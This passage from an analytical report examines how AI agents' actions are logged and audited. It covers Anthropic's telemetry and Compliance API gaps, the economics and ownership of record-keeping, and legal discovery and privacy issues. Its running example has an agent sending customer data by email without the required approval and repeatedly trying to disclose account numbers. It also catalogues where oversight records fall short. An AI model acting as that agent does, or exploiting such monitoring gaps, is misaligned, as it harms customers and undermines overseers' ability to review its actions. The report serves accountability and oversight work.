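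The setting for tool details cuts off any value longer than 512 characters, which is about 85 words of English. The recipient's address would fit, but an account number in the third paragraph of the email might not. If it were cut off, the company couldn't tell from the record whether the agent had followed rule D-2, even with the setting turned on. The company could keep the whole text by exporting the raw exchanges with the model, but those contain the full conversation history, including earlier messages and the results of other tools, which is far more than the complaint calls for.

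Even a well-chosen configuration can leave gaps, so missing events don't prove that the agent was idle. Developers can switch off metrics or events in their own settings unless the administrator locks those choices too. Some companies use a script to supply the login details for their monitoring system, and if that script fails, the system receives nothing from the session until the script works again.

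Claude Code keeps one fuller record even when nothing is exported. It saves a transcript of each session on the developer's computer and, by default, deletes transcripts older than 30 days. Until a transcript is deleted, the only copy may be on the computer of the person whose conduct is in question.

### Following an action into another system

An agent's own telemetry covers only the agent's side of a tool call. In the example, a separate program connects Claude Code to the company's mail system and keeps whatever log its maker designed. Claude Code can record that it called the tool, how long the call took and whether it succeeded, but a record of what the program did in response has to come from that program.

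When tracing is on, Claude Code adds a shared identifier to the requests it sends over the web to MCP servers (the programs that offer tools to an agent), which can link its records to theirs. Tracing is in beta and off by default. If the company routes its model traffic through its own proxy, Claude Code also leaves the identifier out unless someone changes another setting, because some proxies reject requests that contain it. MCP servers that run on the developer's computer don't inherit Claude Code's export settings, so someone has to configure their telemetry separately.

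If everything is in place and the mail program stores the identifier, an investigator can match Claude Code's "mcp_tool" call to the entry for a particular email. Without the identifier, the investigator would have to rely on clues such as the time of the call. The identifier shows only that the two entries belong to the same run. It contains no name, approval or policy, so it doesn't establish who authorized the run.

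### Cowork launched before its audit records did

Cowork uses Claude Code's abilities for general office work, such as organizing files and writing documents. According to its *Release notes*, Anthropic launched Cowork as a research preview for individual subscribers on January 12, 2026, and on February 12 announced a new version of the Enterprise plan that included it.

In late March, Anthropic's *Use Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* (2026) still said that Cowork activity did not appear in audit logs, data exports or the Compliance API, a service that lets companies retrieve records of how their staff use Claude. Conversation history was stored on users' computers, and administrators could not manage or export it centrally. Anthropic told organizations that needed audit trails, "do not enable Cowork for regulated workloads."

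On the same page, Anthropic told administrators that they could use OpenTelemetry to track usage, costs and tool activity, but not as a replacement for audit logging. For a time, a company could get operational data on Cowork but no official audit record. This is the clearest case in Anthropic's products of cost data becoming available before accountability data.

Some customers took the warning seriously. Syracuse University's *Claude Cowork* says the university disabled the agent for everyone in its Claude Enterprise organization, and names the lack of audit coverage as the most critical concern. MintMCP's *Claude Cowork Audit Logging Gap* (2026) made the same point to a wider audience, but the company sells a product that fills part of the gap.

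Cowork became generally available on April 9, and its telemetry improved. Anthropic's *Making Claude Cowork ready for enterprise* describes events for tool calls, files the agent read or changed, and whether a person approved each action or the software allowed it automatically. OpenTelemetry exports can therefore include data directly relevant to accountability as well as cost.

Anthropic later extended the Compliance API to Cowork and Claude Code, at first as a beta for Enterprise customers. Anthropic's announcement, *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code*, is undated, but it mentions Cowork on the web and on phones, which launched on July 7, so the beta probably began after that. *Securing Claude Cowork* (2026), a guide from Harmonic Security, which sells monitoring for AI tools, dates general availability to August 26. If these dates are right, Enterprise customers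 could use Cowork for almost five months before the beta and for more than six months before general availability.

Anthropic may have added audit records after telemetry because they took longer to build, so the order doesn't prove that the company cared more about costs. Telemetry goes straight to a system that the customer runs. The Compliance API returns transcripts from Anthropic's own servers, and Cowork had launched with its history on users' computers, so Anthropic first had to build a way to collect and store it. Whatever the reason for the delay, the agent was on by default before audit records were available.

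### What the Compliance API adds and leaves out

A session record in the Compliance API contains the prompts, responses, content of tool calls, a verified user ID and email address, and the time of each message. In the email example, the record would supply the recipient and the text, both of which the default telemetry lacks.

Anthropic's list of what these records contain doesn't mention approval decisions. Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* says the telemetry includes whether the user approved or rejected each action, or whether existing permissions allowed it. A company with a rule like E-4 would probably need the records for the content and the telemetry for the approval. It can match a user's entries in the two using a shared account identifier.

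Several kinds of use remain outside the session records:

- Customers on the Team plan can export telemetry but cannot use the Compliance API, which Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Compliance API integrations* limits to the Enterprise plan and the Claude Platform, Anthropic's service for developers.
- On the Claude Platform, the API covers administrative events and actions such as file downloads, but not prompts or responses. A company that builds its own agent there has to record those itself.
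- The beta left out Claude Code on the web and sessions that run through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud's Vertex AI or Microsoft Foundry.
- Sessions under zero data retention, an arrangement in which Anthropic doesn't keep the customer's data, don't appear at all, according to Anthropic.

The last exclusion results from the customer's own privacy choice, while the first depends on which plan the customer pays for. Cowork sessions that begin on the web or in the mobile app send telemetry without text, and no setting changes that. A Team customer therefore can't get the text of those sessions through either route.

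Whether a product records text by default can also vary between versions. Current versions of the Claude desktop app leave prompts, responses and tool inputs out of Cowork's telemetry unless an administrator chooses to include them. Some older versions include them when the administrator has set no policy. A company running both could collect sensitive text from some employees and only metadata from others, without having chosen either.

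### Plans, retention and the meaning of "audit log"

Anthropic's records differ in who can have them, how long they last and what they contain.

| Record | What a customer has to do | Content | How long it lasts | Where it is available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code transcript | Nothing | Text of the session | 30 days by default | The user's computer |
| Claude Code telemetry | Configure an export | Costs, timings and permission decisions, with text optional | As long as the customer keeps it | Claude accounts, API keys and outside cloud services |
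| Cowork telemetry | Enter the address of a monitoring system | Similar to Claude Code, with text optional for some sessions | As long as the customer keeps it | Team and Enterprise |
| Audit log export | Request a file | Sign-ins, settings, and the creation or deletion of chats, without their text | Past 180 days | Enterprise |
| Compliance API activity feed | Enable the API | Logins, administrative actions and configuration changes | Six years | Enterprise and Claude Platform |
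| Compliance API session records | Enable the API | Prompts, responses and tool calls | 30 days for local sessions in organizations with health-privacy settings | Enterprise |

The record kept longest, the activity feed, contains little about what agents did. Anthropic says it keeps the feed's entries for six years. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans*, administrators can get only the most recent 30 days of Cowork sessions from employees' computers if their organization has turned on settings for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, or less if the organization's retention period is shorter. A hospital could find out who changed a setting five years ago but not what an agent did with a patient's file last quarter, unless it had copied the transcripts elsewhere in time.

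The feed starts recording when the customer first enables the Compliance API. Anthropic doesn't fill in earlier activity, so a company that enables the API in response to a complaint will find nothing in the feed from before that day. Harmonic Security therefore recommends turning the API on before anyone uses Cowork, or even while Cowork is still disabled.

The term "audit log" can mislead buyers. The events Anthropic lists for its audit log export cover people's use of their accounts, such as signing in, creating a chat, deleting a project or inviting a colleague. None covers Cowork, and Harmonic Security confirmed in September 2026 that this was still the case. Audit logs in Cursor, a coding tool with its own agents, have a similar limit. Cursor's *Compliance and Monitoring* says they are part of the Enterprise plan and cover sign-ins, roles, keys and settings, but never prompts, agent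 output or generated code. To record those, customers have to use hooks, small programs that run at set points in the agent's work.

Both companies include audit logs in their Enterprise plans, but those logs mostly record how people manage the product. An investigator who wants to know what the agent did has to look elsewhere.

Software vendors have long reserved better records for higher plans, and Microsoft once charged extra for key security logs. Vendors also put detailed cost data behind higher plans. In November 2026, Anthropic introduced a way to track spending by client or charge code, and offered the beta only to eligible Enterprise organizations. Everyone who receives a response from the model gets basic token counts, but a breakdown that a finance department can use may cost more, as a session transcript does.

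All of this is what makers say their products record, but the products may not record everything they should. In 2025 the security researcher Zack Korman reported that Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, had failed to write some expected entries to its audit log. A company can look for such gaps by giving an agent a harmless task and checking that every step appears in the record. Otherwise, it may discover a missing entry only when it needs that entry to answer a complaint.

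## Who pays for agent records, who decides on them and who benefits?

The organization that runs an AI agent pays for any record of the agent's actions, but much of the benefit may go to a customer who needs to show that something went wrong. The same mismatch can exist within the organization, when a technical team pays for storage and decides what to keep, but the people who need the records to answer complaints work in another department. Cost data seldom has this problem, because the team that pays the bill also keeps the savings. Either mismatch explains missing records better than the price of storage does, since a busy agent's record can cost well under a cent per run.

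### When a record pays for itself

An organization gets most of the value of an audit record when somebody disputes what an agent did. Let p be the chance of a disputed incident in a given year, L the loss that a good record would avert, and s the share of L that would otherwise fall on the organization. If the record costs C a year, the organization gains only if

p × s × L > C

If we count the losses of everyone the incident affects, the record is worth keeping when p × L > C. If C falls between these two amounts, the organization saves money by not keeping a record that would have been worth its cost.

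Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company runs a small agent with a 10% chance of a serious dispute each year. Keeping a record costs $16,000 a year and would avert $400,000 of losses if a dispute occurred. The expected benefit is $40,000 a year, more than twice the cost. But if customers bear three-quarters of the losses, the company's share of that benefit is only $10,000, so it is $6,000 a year better off without the record. The company would have to bear at least 40% of the losses to break even.

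L includes only the losses that a record helps prevent, so it is smaller than the whole harm from an incident. In the earlier example, a record could not have undone the email's disclosure, but the company could have used one to find out quickly whose details the email contained and whether the agent had sent others like it. The company could then have warned customer 4417 and stopped the next such email.

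The chance of a dispute is hard to estimate, partly because an organization without records may never learn about its incidents. Missing records can also keep s low, since a customer who can't show that an agent caused the harm will struggle to recover the loss. A detailed record may help the customer's lawyers, which gives the organization another reason to be cautious about keeping one.

### When someone else bears the loss

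Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge University, made a similar argument about computer security in *Why Information Security is Hard* in December 2001. He held that perverse incentives cause at least as much insecurity as technical weaknesses do, and rejected the common view that better technical measures would solve the problem. In *The Threat*, he later wrote that systems fail when one person, Alice, guards them and another, Bob, pays for the failure.

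Anderson and Schneier (2005), in *Economics of Information Security*, describe a case similar to agent records. Hospital record systems had thorough billing functions, which suited the administrators who specified them, but protected patients' privacy less well. The patients had no part in choosing the systems.

Their other example is cash machines. In Britain and the Netherlands, weak regulation let banks pass the cost of fraud to their customers, so the banks had too little reason to prevent it. American banks generally had to refund a disputed withdrawal unless they could show that the customer was cheating. Yet British banks spent more on security than American banks and still suffered more fraud. A low s can therefore lead to misdirected spending as well as low spending, because staff who can dismiss a complaint have little reason to find out what caused it. A company could likewise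 spend heavily on monitoring its agents and still not store the name of the person who approved an email.

Anderson's argument fits an agent that deals with outsiders, such as one that sends emails about customers, but it fits less well when an agent damages its own organization. If an agent deletes the company's product database, the company bears nearly all of the loss, so s is close to 1. The argument would predict good records in that case, so their absence needs another explanation.

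The company may bear the loss while the team that pays for the record doesn't. If a platform team pays $16,000 from its own budget and the legal department pays any settlement, then s is close to zero for the platform team. The head of the company could correct this, but only if they noticed the problem before a dispute.

### Why cost data does better

Suppose an agent wastes $3,000 a month by repeating the same database query. The team sees the excess on its next bill, fixes the agent, and pays $3,000 less the month after. In the formula, p is close to 1 because a bill arrives every month, and s is close to 1 if the company charges each team for its own use. C is small because the provider counts the tokens anyway. By contrast, the benefit of an audit record may come years later, after the manager who paid for it has changed jobs.

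The advantage is largest when a team cuts an existing bill. Practitioners in the FinOps Foundation's *State of FinOps 2026* (2026) complained that they get little credit for costs they prevent. "Once you fix it, it's gone," one said. A team that designs an agent to use fewer tokens from the start has no earlier bill to compare with, and a team that prevents a dispute has a similar problem.

Members of the FinOps community have proposed remedies such as counting cost work in performance reviews and lowering the internal charges of teams that do well. Both would strengthen the incentive to control costs, but economic theory suggests that records could get worse as a result.

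### Rewarding the task that is easier to measure

An organization may want good records and still not get them if it rewards its staff for something else. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modeled an employee who has several tasks, some easier to measure than others. (The "agent" in the title is the employee, not an AI agent.) Their opening example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would put more effort into the basic skills on the test and less into curiosity and creative thinking.

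In a simple version of the model, an engineer divides effort between cutting the cost of AI agents (t₁) and keeping good records of them (t₂). The employer pays a fixed wage, plus a rate α₁ for each unit of measured cost-cutting and α₂ for each unit of measured record-keeping. The engineer finds an extra hour equally tiring on either task. If α₁ is higher than α₂, an hour on costs always earns more than an hour on records, so the engineer spends every hour on costs. If the employer can't measure record-keeping, α₂ has to be zero, and any reward for cutting costs, however small, leads the engineer to spend no time on records.

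In the full model, the employer chooses the rates to maximize

B(t) − K(t) − ½ r αᵀΣα

B is the benefit of the work and K is the employee's cost of effort. The last term is the cost of making pay uncertain. It grows with r, the employee's dislike of risk, and with Σ, the noise in the measures. A high rate is expensive when a measure is noisy, because pay then depends partly on luck. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that when tasks compete for attention, difficulty in measuring one also reduces the best reward for the others. The best contract may even be a flat wage, provided people will do some of each task without extra pay.

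Their model also implies that each task should belong to one person, and that the employer should group the easily measured tasks into one job and the rest into another. An employer can use rules instead of rewards. For example, a company could refuse to let an agent go live until its approvals reach a separate log.

The theory fits an engineer who both watches the AI bill and decides how much of each run to record. Storing less text saves money immediately, while a missing approval may never come up in that engineer's performance review. The theory fits less well where separate teams handle cost and compliance, because separating those jobs is the model's recommended solution. In those companies, the problem may be that neither team is responsible for agent records.

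Record-keeping can be measured. Nian and colleagues' coverage rates are one way, and a manager could run a simpler test by picking 20 past actions at random and asking the team who approved each one. An organization that doesn't reward good records may never have tried to measure them. It is also unclear how many companies reward engineers for cutting AI costs, since FinOps practitioners are still asking for such rewards.

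### Is storage too expensive?

Organizations pay a lot for monitoring. Splunk, a monitoring company owned by Cisco, surveyed 2,050 IT operations and engineering staff for its *State of Observability 2026* (2026). 57% said that observability cost more than the infrastructure it monitored, and half had received a surprise telemetry bill during the year (Pogorelec, 2026, *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations*). Splunk has an interest in these results because it sells tools that it markets as a way to make such costs predictable.

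AI agents add to the volume of telemetry. According to Splunk's general manager, an agent in production emits four to five times as much (Dubie, 2026, *AI agents drive up telemetry costs, complicate network observability*). But how a company stores an agent's text can make a much larger difference.

An agent might make 20,000 runs a day, with 50 model calls in each run. Language models retain nothing between calls, so the software resends the conversation each time, about 400 KB of text in this example. A tracing tool that saves the full input of every call would store 20,000 × 50 × 400 KB, or 400 GB a day. Most of that is repeated text, and saving one 400 KB transcript per run instead would take 8 GB a day.

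The table assumes that a monitoring service charges $0.50 to take in each gigabyte and that keeping a gigabyte costs $0.02 a month. These are round numbers for illustration. Real prices depend on the vendor and the contract.

| | Every call in full | One transcript per run |
|---|---|---|
| Data per day | 400 GB | 8 GB |
| Taking in a year of data | $73,000 | $1,460 |
| Keeping the latest 365 days of data | $35,040 a year | $701 a year |
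| Total per year | $108,040 | $2,161 |
| Cost per run | 1.5 cents | 0.03 cents |

Different prices would change the totals but not the 50-fold difference between the columns, as long as both methods use the same service. The difference would be smaller if the context grew during each run, because the final transcript would then be longer than the average input. If the context grew steadily from nothing to 800 KB, the transcripts would take up 16 GB a day and the difference would fall to 25-fold.

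Even logging every call in full costs little compared with running the model. At about four characters per token, 400 KB is roughly 100,000 tokens, so 50 calls use 5 million. If a provider charged just ten cents per million tokens, the model would cost 50 cents per run, more than 30 times the cost of the logging.

The advantage of full copies is that they show exactly what the model received at each step, which matters if the software shortened or rewrote the conversation partway through. A company could get most of that benefit by saving the transcript and a note of each change.

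Labor can easily cost more than storage. At $75 an hour, an engineer who spends four hours a week maintaining software that removes sensitive details adds $15,600 a year. If reviewers at the same rate spend 15 minutes on one run in every thousand, or 20 runs a day, that adds about $137,000 a year. Fifteen minutes is enough to check the agent's main actions but not to read 400 KB of text, about the length of a novel.

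A company can skip this review and still have evidence when someone complains, but nobody may notice violations that lead to no complaint. Transcripts and redaction alone would cost about $17,800 a year, or a quarter of a cent per run. If the company bore a quarter of the losses, the record would pay for itself once it reduced total expected losses by about one cent per run. The company's small share of the losses is therefore a weak explanation for missing records on an agent this busy.

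It is a better explanation for small agents. An agent with 20 runs a day would need about $2 of storage a year but could need the same $15,600 of labor, close to the $16,000 in the first example. A company with many small agents could share the redaction software among them, but someone would have to organize the sharing.

Storage prices also can't explain why approvals are missing, since each one takes up only a few bytes.

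Monitoring bills can explain why companies cut back on records they already have. Kobie (2026), in *Enterprises are being stung by unexpected AI bills*, reports Splunk's results for the UK, where a third said that surprise telemetry costs had led them to reduce data coverage or retention. It is unclear from the article whether that is a third of all respondents or of those with surprise costs. Either way, these organizations responded to a visible expense by giving up data whose value might not become clear until much later.

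However, monitoring budgets are still growing. Grafana Labs' *The State of Observability, 2026* (2026) covers 300 IT and engineering decision-makers, of whom 78% had increased observability spending in the past year and 97% saw at least some value in the increase. Grafana Labs sells monitoring products, but if its figures are even roughly right, many organizations can afford to record more about their agents. What they record depends on who decides how to spend the money.

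### Who is responsible for watching agents?

*AI Agent Adoption Creates Risk as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* (Palmer, 2026) reports that 38% of respondents to Splunk's survey said their organization had no clearly defined ownership and accountability for monitoring AI. On another question, 42% said their main challenge in observing AI was that another team was responsible for it. These are different problems, because some of the 42% may work at companies where AI has an owner in another department. Splunk surveyed only operations and engineering staff, so the other team may in some cases be a capable security or data science group.

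The questions were also about monitoring in general, which includes catching false answers and slow responses. An organization could have a clear owner for that monitoring and still have nobody responsible for keeping a record of approvals. The share with no owner for audit records may therefore be higher than 38%, but Splunk's question doesn't measure how much higher.

*Avoid the hidden costs of AI agents* (Gibson, 2026) reports that 87% of Splunk's respondents called AI monitoring a priority, so lack of interest isn't the main obstacle. But 54% had no clear business outcomes for it, and without a stated purpose, a team has little basis for recording an approver's name rather than another measure of speed. Although 67% of respondents used a single observability platform, sharing a tool doesn't settle who owns the records.

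Pogorelec gives the example of an agent that gets stuck in a loop and calls an internal service thousands of times a minute. This looks like a performance failure to engineers and an attack to the security team. The cost team would probably notice a jump in spending. An agent that sends an email without the required approval may cause none of these signals, so the teams may have no alarm to bring them together.

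### What each team measures

Different teams look at the same agent for different reasons. The last column of the table below shows each team's usual measures applied to the email run that Ortiz started and Chen approved.

| Team | What it mainly measures | Who it commonly reports to | What it would see in the email run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability engineers | Errors, response times, uptime | Head of engineering or chief technology officer | No errors and a wait of about six minutes |
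| FinOps | Spending by team, forecasts, waste | Chief technology or information officer | A cost of $0.04 |
| Security | Suspicious logins, attacks, data leaks | Chief information security officer | A valid login, and perhaps a blocked email |
| Compliance | Whether staff follow laws and company rules | Chief compliance officer or general counsel | Nothing, unless another team gives it the approval record |
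| Business unit | Completed work, revenue, customer satisfaction | Head of the unit | A finished task |

Reporting lines vary between companies, and of those given here, only the one for FinOps comes from a survey. In the FinOps Foundation's 2026 results, 78% of 523 practices reported to the chief technology or chief information officer, up 18 percentage points from 2023. Another 12% reported to the chief operating officer and 8% to the chief financial officer, according to the foundation's *State of FinOps Keynote* (2026).

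Many cost teams work under the same executive as the engineers who set up an agent's telemetry. If the cost team wants a new field, that executive can tell the engineers to add it. Compliance staff more often have to ask a different part of the company to do the work and pay for the storage.

Senior support also seems to matter. Of the FinOps teams that work with executives at vice-president level or above, 53% influenced the choice of cloud services, compared with 24% of those that reach only directors. The Foundation's summary gives 12% for the second group, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Access to executives may not cause the influence, because companies that take costs seriously may provide both. Still, such access is one thing a compliance team could lack.

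Many chief AI officers have little authority over spending, which may limit their ability to bring these interests together. Verdantix's *Too Many Stakeholders Are Spoiling The AI Broth* (2026) reports that about 48% of respondents had such an officer, but only 4% named that person as the final decision-maker on major AI investments. Verdantix also found that AI budgets were becoming centralized faster than decision-making authority.

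Slow approvals give business units a reason to avoid central teams altogether. Amazon Web Services interviewed 154 executives for a report described in *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (Markovic, 2026). Some of their companies still used reviews designed for six-month IT projects. If approval for a two-week experiment takes a month, some teams stop asking. Those teams would have to wait the month to get a proper record, and an agent that nobody registers is unlikely to have one. A rule against launching agents without approval logs could make this worse if it adds to the delay. Amazon sells AI services, so it benefits from short reviews, and Markovic doesn't say how many teams had stopped asking.

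### When nobody owns the decision

In some organizations, it is unclear who owns a decision, as well as who keeps the record of it. Pogorelec (2026), in *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, describes a November survey by the technology consultancy Avanade of 3,600 business decision-makers at companies with more than $500 million in revenue. In the survey, 37% said that AI had confused who owns a decision, though it is unclear whether this is a share of all respondents or only of those whose companies had adopted AI quickly.

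A better log can't show who is responsible for an agent's refunds if the company hasn't decided. Engineers could add a "responsible person" field, but they would have nothing reliable to put in it. Shared agent accounts make this harder because they hide even who started the task. Managers first have to give someone authority over the agent's decisions.

Avanade's respondents seemed to care about governance as well as speed. Strong governance, access controls and responsible use were among the highest priorities for 45% of them, compared with 26% for deploying AI as fast as possible. Security, privacy and compliance was also the most common area of heavy AI investment, at 47%. But these answers don't show that the money is spent on agent records, and executives may find it easier to endorse governance in a survey than to delay a launch for it.

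### Or are the tools just new?

A simpler explanation is that organizations haven't had time to build good records. About half of Splunk's respondents said their observability tools weren't built to watch AI, according to Pogorelec's article on that survey. Cost tools for AI are immature as well, since 55% said they couldn't accurately control AI costs. If incentives were the whole explanation, organizations should be much better at controlling AI costs.

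Monitoring practices can also improve quickly. Dimensional Research (2026) found that the share of organizations in its top two levels of observability maturity rose from 41% to 60% in a year. Gibson reports that in Splunk's survey, the share of respondents whose observability and security teams shared data rose from 74% to 84%, and the share able to trace performance problems to security causes rose from 65% to 73%. A monitoring company published each survey, but all three measures rose.

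However, these figures mostly concern finding and fixing technical problems, and none measures whether a company can show who approved an agent's action. Fixing technical problems benefits the teams that pay for the tools, so the incentive explanation would also predict these improvements.

If the main problem is that the tools are new, approvals and long retention should become as routine as token counts as the tools mature. If incentives matter more, records should improve fastest where the people who need them can make the technical team provide them. Anthropic's Cowork fits both explanations, since its audit records came later than its cost data but still arrived within months.

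## Does a detailed record protect an organization or expose it?

A detailed record helps an organization that followed its own rules and hurts one that broke them, but the organization has to decide what to record before it knows whether it will follow them. US law punishes companies for destroying evidence, but generally not for failing to create it. New EU rules that apply from December 9, 2026 give software makers a stronger reason to keep records, although the rules don't cover most of the harm an office agent is likely to cause.

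### Why lawyers advise companies to write less down

Before a US trial, each side can demand relevant documents and data from the other, a process called discovery. Suppose customer 4417 sued over the email, and the agent's log showed that the company's filter had blocked 40 other emails containing account numbers that month. The company would cite the log as evidence that its filter worked, while the customer's lawyer would cite it as evidence that the company knew its agent kept trying to disclose account numbers and left it running.

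Logs can also leak. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, had left a database open to the internet. The database held more than a million log entries, which included users' chats.

Investigations of cyberattacks provide the best evidence that fear of lawsuits changes what companies write down. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) is based on 69 interviews with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and others. All 23 lawyers said they didn't always encourage investigators to write a final report, and about half normally told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers requested a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases, because "we would have to document all the screw ups."

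The lawyers doubted they could keep such reports out of discovery. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to get legal advice, and a related rule protects documents prepared for a lawsuit. But in 2020 a court made the bank Capital One hand over the report on its breach. One lawyer said that about 75% of cases had ended in a written report before that ruling, and that at least 75% now ended without one. Lawyers also worried about written recommendations. If investigators list nine improvements and the client makes three, the list could become evidence of negligence after the next attack.

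Investigators told Schwarcz and colleagues that without a report, a company struggles to check later whether it has fixed its weaknesses. Lawyers were more willing to allow a report when the company's security had been good, so the worst failures tended to be the least documented.

Interviews can't establish how common a practice is or what causes it, a limitation noted in the study. Most of the interviewees also thought fear of legal discovery rarely stopped companies from testing their security before an attack, because the benefits outweighed the legal risk.

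Unlike these reports, agent logs are generated automatically and consist mostly of facts. One lawyer who allowed reports asked for "no adjectives, no adverbs", and an entry like "Chen, 14:07" has neither. But privilege is unlikely to cover a log that a company produces in its daily business, so a company worried that its log will expose it has to avoid creating it or delete it early.

There seems to be no direct evidence that companies deliberately keep agent logs thin for legal reasons. Schwarcz and colleagues documented lawyers discouraging reports after cyberattacks, but the idea that the same caution applies to agent logs is only an inference. Opt-in text capture and unclear ownership could produce the same gaps without a legal motive.

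### What happened to ChatGPT's logs

In December 2023, *The New York Times* sued OpenAI for copying its articles to train the models behind ChatGPT. The *Times* and other publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs to see how often it reproduced their work.

Magistrate Judge Ona Wang at first refused to make OpenAI preserve everything. But on May 13, 2025, she told the company to keep all output logs it would otherwise delete, even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law might require it (Wang, 2025, *Order*). OpenAI hadn't said whether it would preserve this data without an order, and the publishers had presented evidence that the volume of data was significant. District Judge Sidney Stein left the order in place that June, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

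The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended OpenAI's duty to save new data as of September 26, 2025. OpenAI still had to keep most of what it had already set aside, but not conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. It also had to keep saving new data from accounts linked to websites the publishers named.

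OpenAI then had to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. Stein rejected the company's privacy objection because Wang had weighed users' privacy against the relevance of the logs, as ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports. In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

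The publishers asked for sanctions in July 2026. They allege that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations after the lawsuit began, kept deleting after the May order, and therefore had to replace more than a million of the 20 million conversations selected for them (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They want the judge to find that the full logs would have shown ChatGPT systematically reproducing their work, and to tell the jury so. OpenAI replied in August that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). No ruling had been reported by early December.

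A cautious lawyer could use this case to argue for either policy. OpenAI had to give its opponents conversations that it had kept, and it may face a penalty for those it deleted. Few companies that use agents would face demands on this scale, since the publishers were looking for copied text across a service with a vast number of users. But a court can override any company's promise to delete transcripts after 30 days, so sensitive text is safest if it is never recorded.

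### What privacy law allows

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, limits what companies record about people even if nobody sues. Its data minimization principle restricts personal data to what is necessary for a stated purpose, and its storage limitation principle lets a company keep data that identifies people only for as long as that purpose requires. Possible future usefulness is too vague a purpose to justify keeping every email an agent drafts. It is much easier to defend keeping records that show who approved emails containing customer data, for as long as customers can bring claims. The GDPR also requires companies to be able to demonstrate compliance, so keeping no records is also risky.

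The log of the email run also records what two employees do. Over a year, it would show when Ortiz starts work, how long Chen takes to approve an email and how often Chen rejects one. An employer might want to use this in performance reviews, but the GDPR restricts the use of data for purposes incompatible with the one it was collected for. Consent rarely solves the problem, because employees can't easily refuse their employer. In Germany, a works council, which employees elect, has a say over technology that can monitor their behavior or performance.

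Employers also have to be open about monitoring. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled for a man whose employer had read his messages, partly because the Romanian courts hadn't checked whether the employer had warned him about the extent of the monitoring.

A company can avoid some of these problems by keeping an audit record that leaves out the text of messages. The table shows how this might work for the email run.

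| Full field | Version without the text | What the company can still show | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names of Ortiz and Chen | Staff numbers, with the names in a separate file | Who set the task and who approved the email | Very little, if the separate file survives |
| Recipient's address | Customer number, or only the part after the @ | Whether the email left the company | With only part of the address, who received it |
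| Customer data the agent read | Names of the fields, such as "account number" | What the agent could have disclosed | The actual values |
| Result of the rule D-2 check | Rule, version and result | That the filter allowed the email | Any way to check the filter's decision |
| Text of the email | A fingerprint computed from the text | Whether a copy from someone else matches what the agent sent | The text itself, if nobody has a copy |

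For rule D-2, on account numbers, the company would have to trust its filter. If the recipient supplied a copy of the email, the company could compute the copy's fingerprint and compare it with the stored one. A match would show that the agent sent exactly that text. But changing a single character changes the fingerprint, so a footer added by the mail server would prevent a match.

The GDPR still covers the record after the text is removed, because a staff number is personal data if the company can link it to Chen. A company could also keep the text in a separate, encrypted store for 90 days and the rest of the record for several years. It could then answer a complaint fully in week nine, but only partly in the second year.

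### Destroying a record and never creating one

US courts expect a company to suspend routine deletion once it can reasonably anticipate a lawsuit. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers electronic data that a company should have kept but lost because it didn't take reasonable steps to preserve it. If other sources can replace the data, the rule imposes no penalty. If they can't, and the loss harms the other side, the judge may order measures to repair the harm, such as barring the company from using related evidence.

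The harshest penalties apply only if the company meant to deprive its opponent of the data. The judge may then tell the jury to presume that the data was unfavorable to the company, or decide the case against the company.

Rule 37(e) doesn't require anyone to create a record. If the company deleted Chen's approval the day after customer 4417 threatened to sue, it could face severe penalties. If its software had never stored approvals, the company would have had nothing to preserve and wouldn't have broken the rule, though it might still lose the case because it couldn't prove that anyone approved the email. A company that fears its records therefore has a reason to record little from the start, unless another law requires those records.

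### The crash data Tesla said it didn't have

In a lawsuit over Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, the parties spent a long time disputing whether a record existed. Autopilot isn't a language-model agent, but the plaintiffs had the familiar problem that the company they were suing controlled the data about what its system had done.

In April 2019 a Tesla driver using Autopilot in Florida bent down to pick up a phone. The car went through a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked vehicle, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. Tesla said it couldn't find key data about the crash.

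The plaintiffs hired a hacker known as greentheonly to examine a copy of the data on the car's Autopilot unit. Within minutes he found the missing data, which had been marked for deletion. He also found confirmation that Tesla had received it moments after the crash, according to a *Washington Post* report quoted in FlowingData's *Hacker accesses crash data against Tesla in 243m ruling* (2025). Tesla later said in court that the data had been on its servers all along, The Spokesman-Review reports. The company called this an honest mistake, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*.

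In August 2025 the jury held Tesla 33% responsible. The jury awarded $42.5 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025). Tesla appealed, and in July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict or reduce the punitive damages, according to the Chinese news site ifeng (2026).

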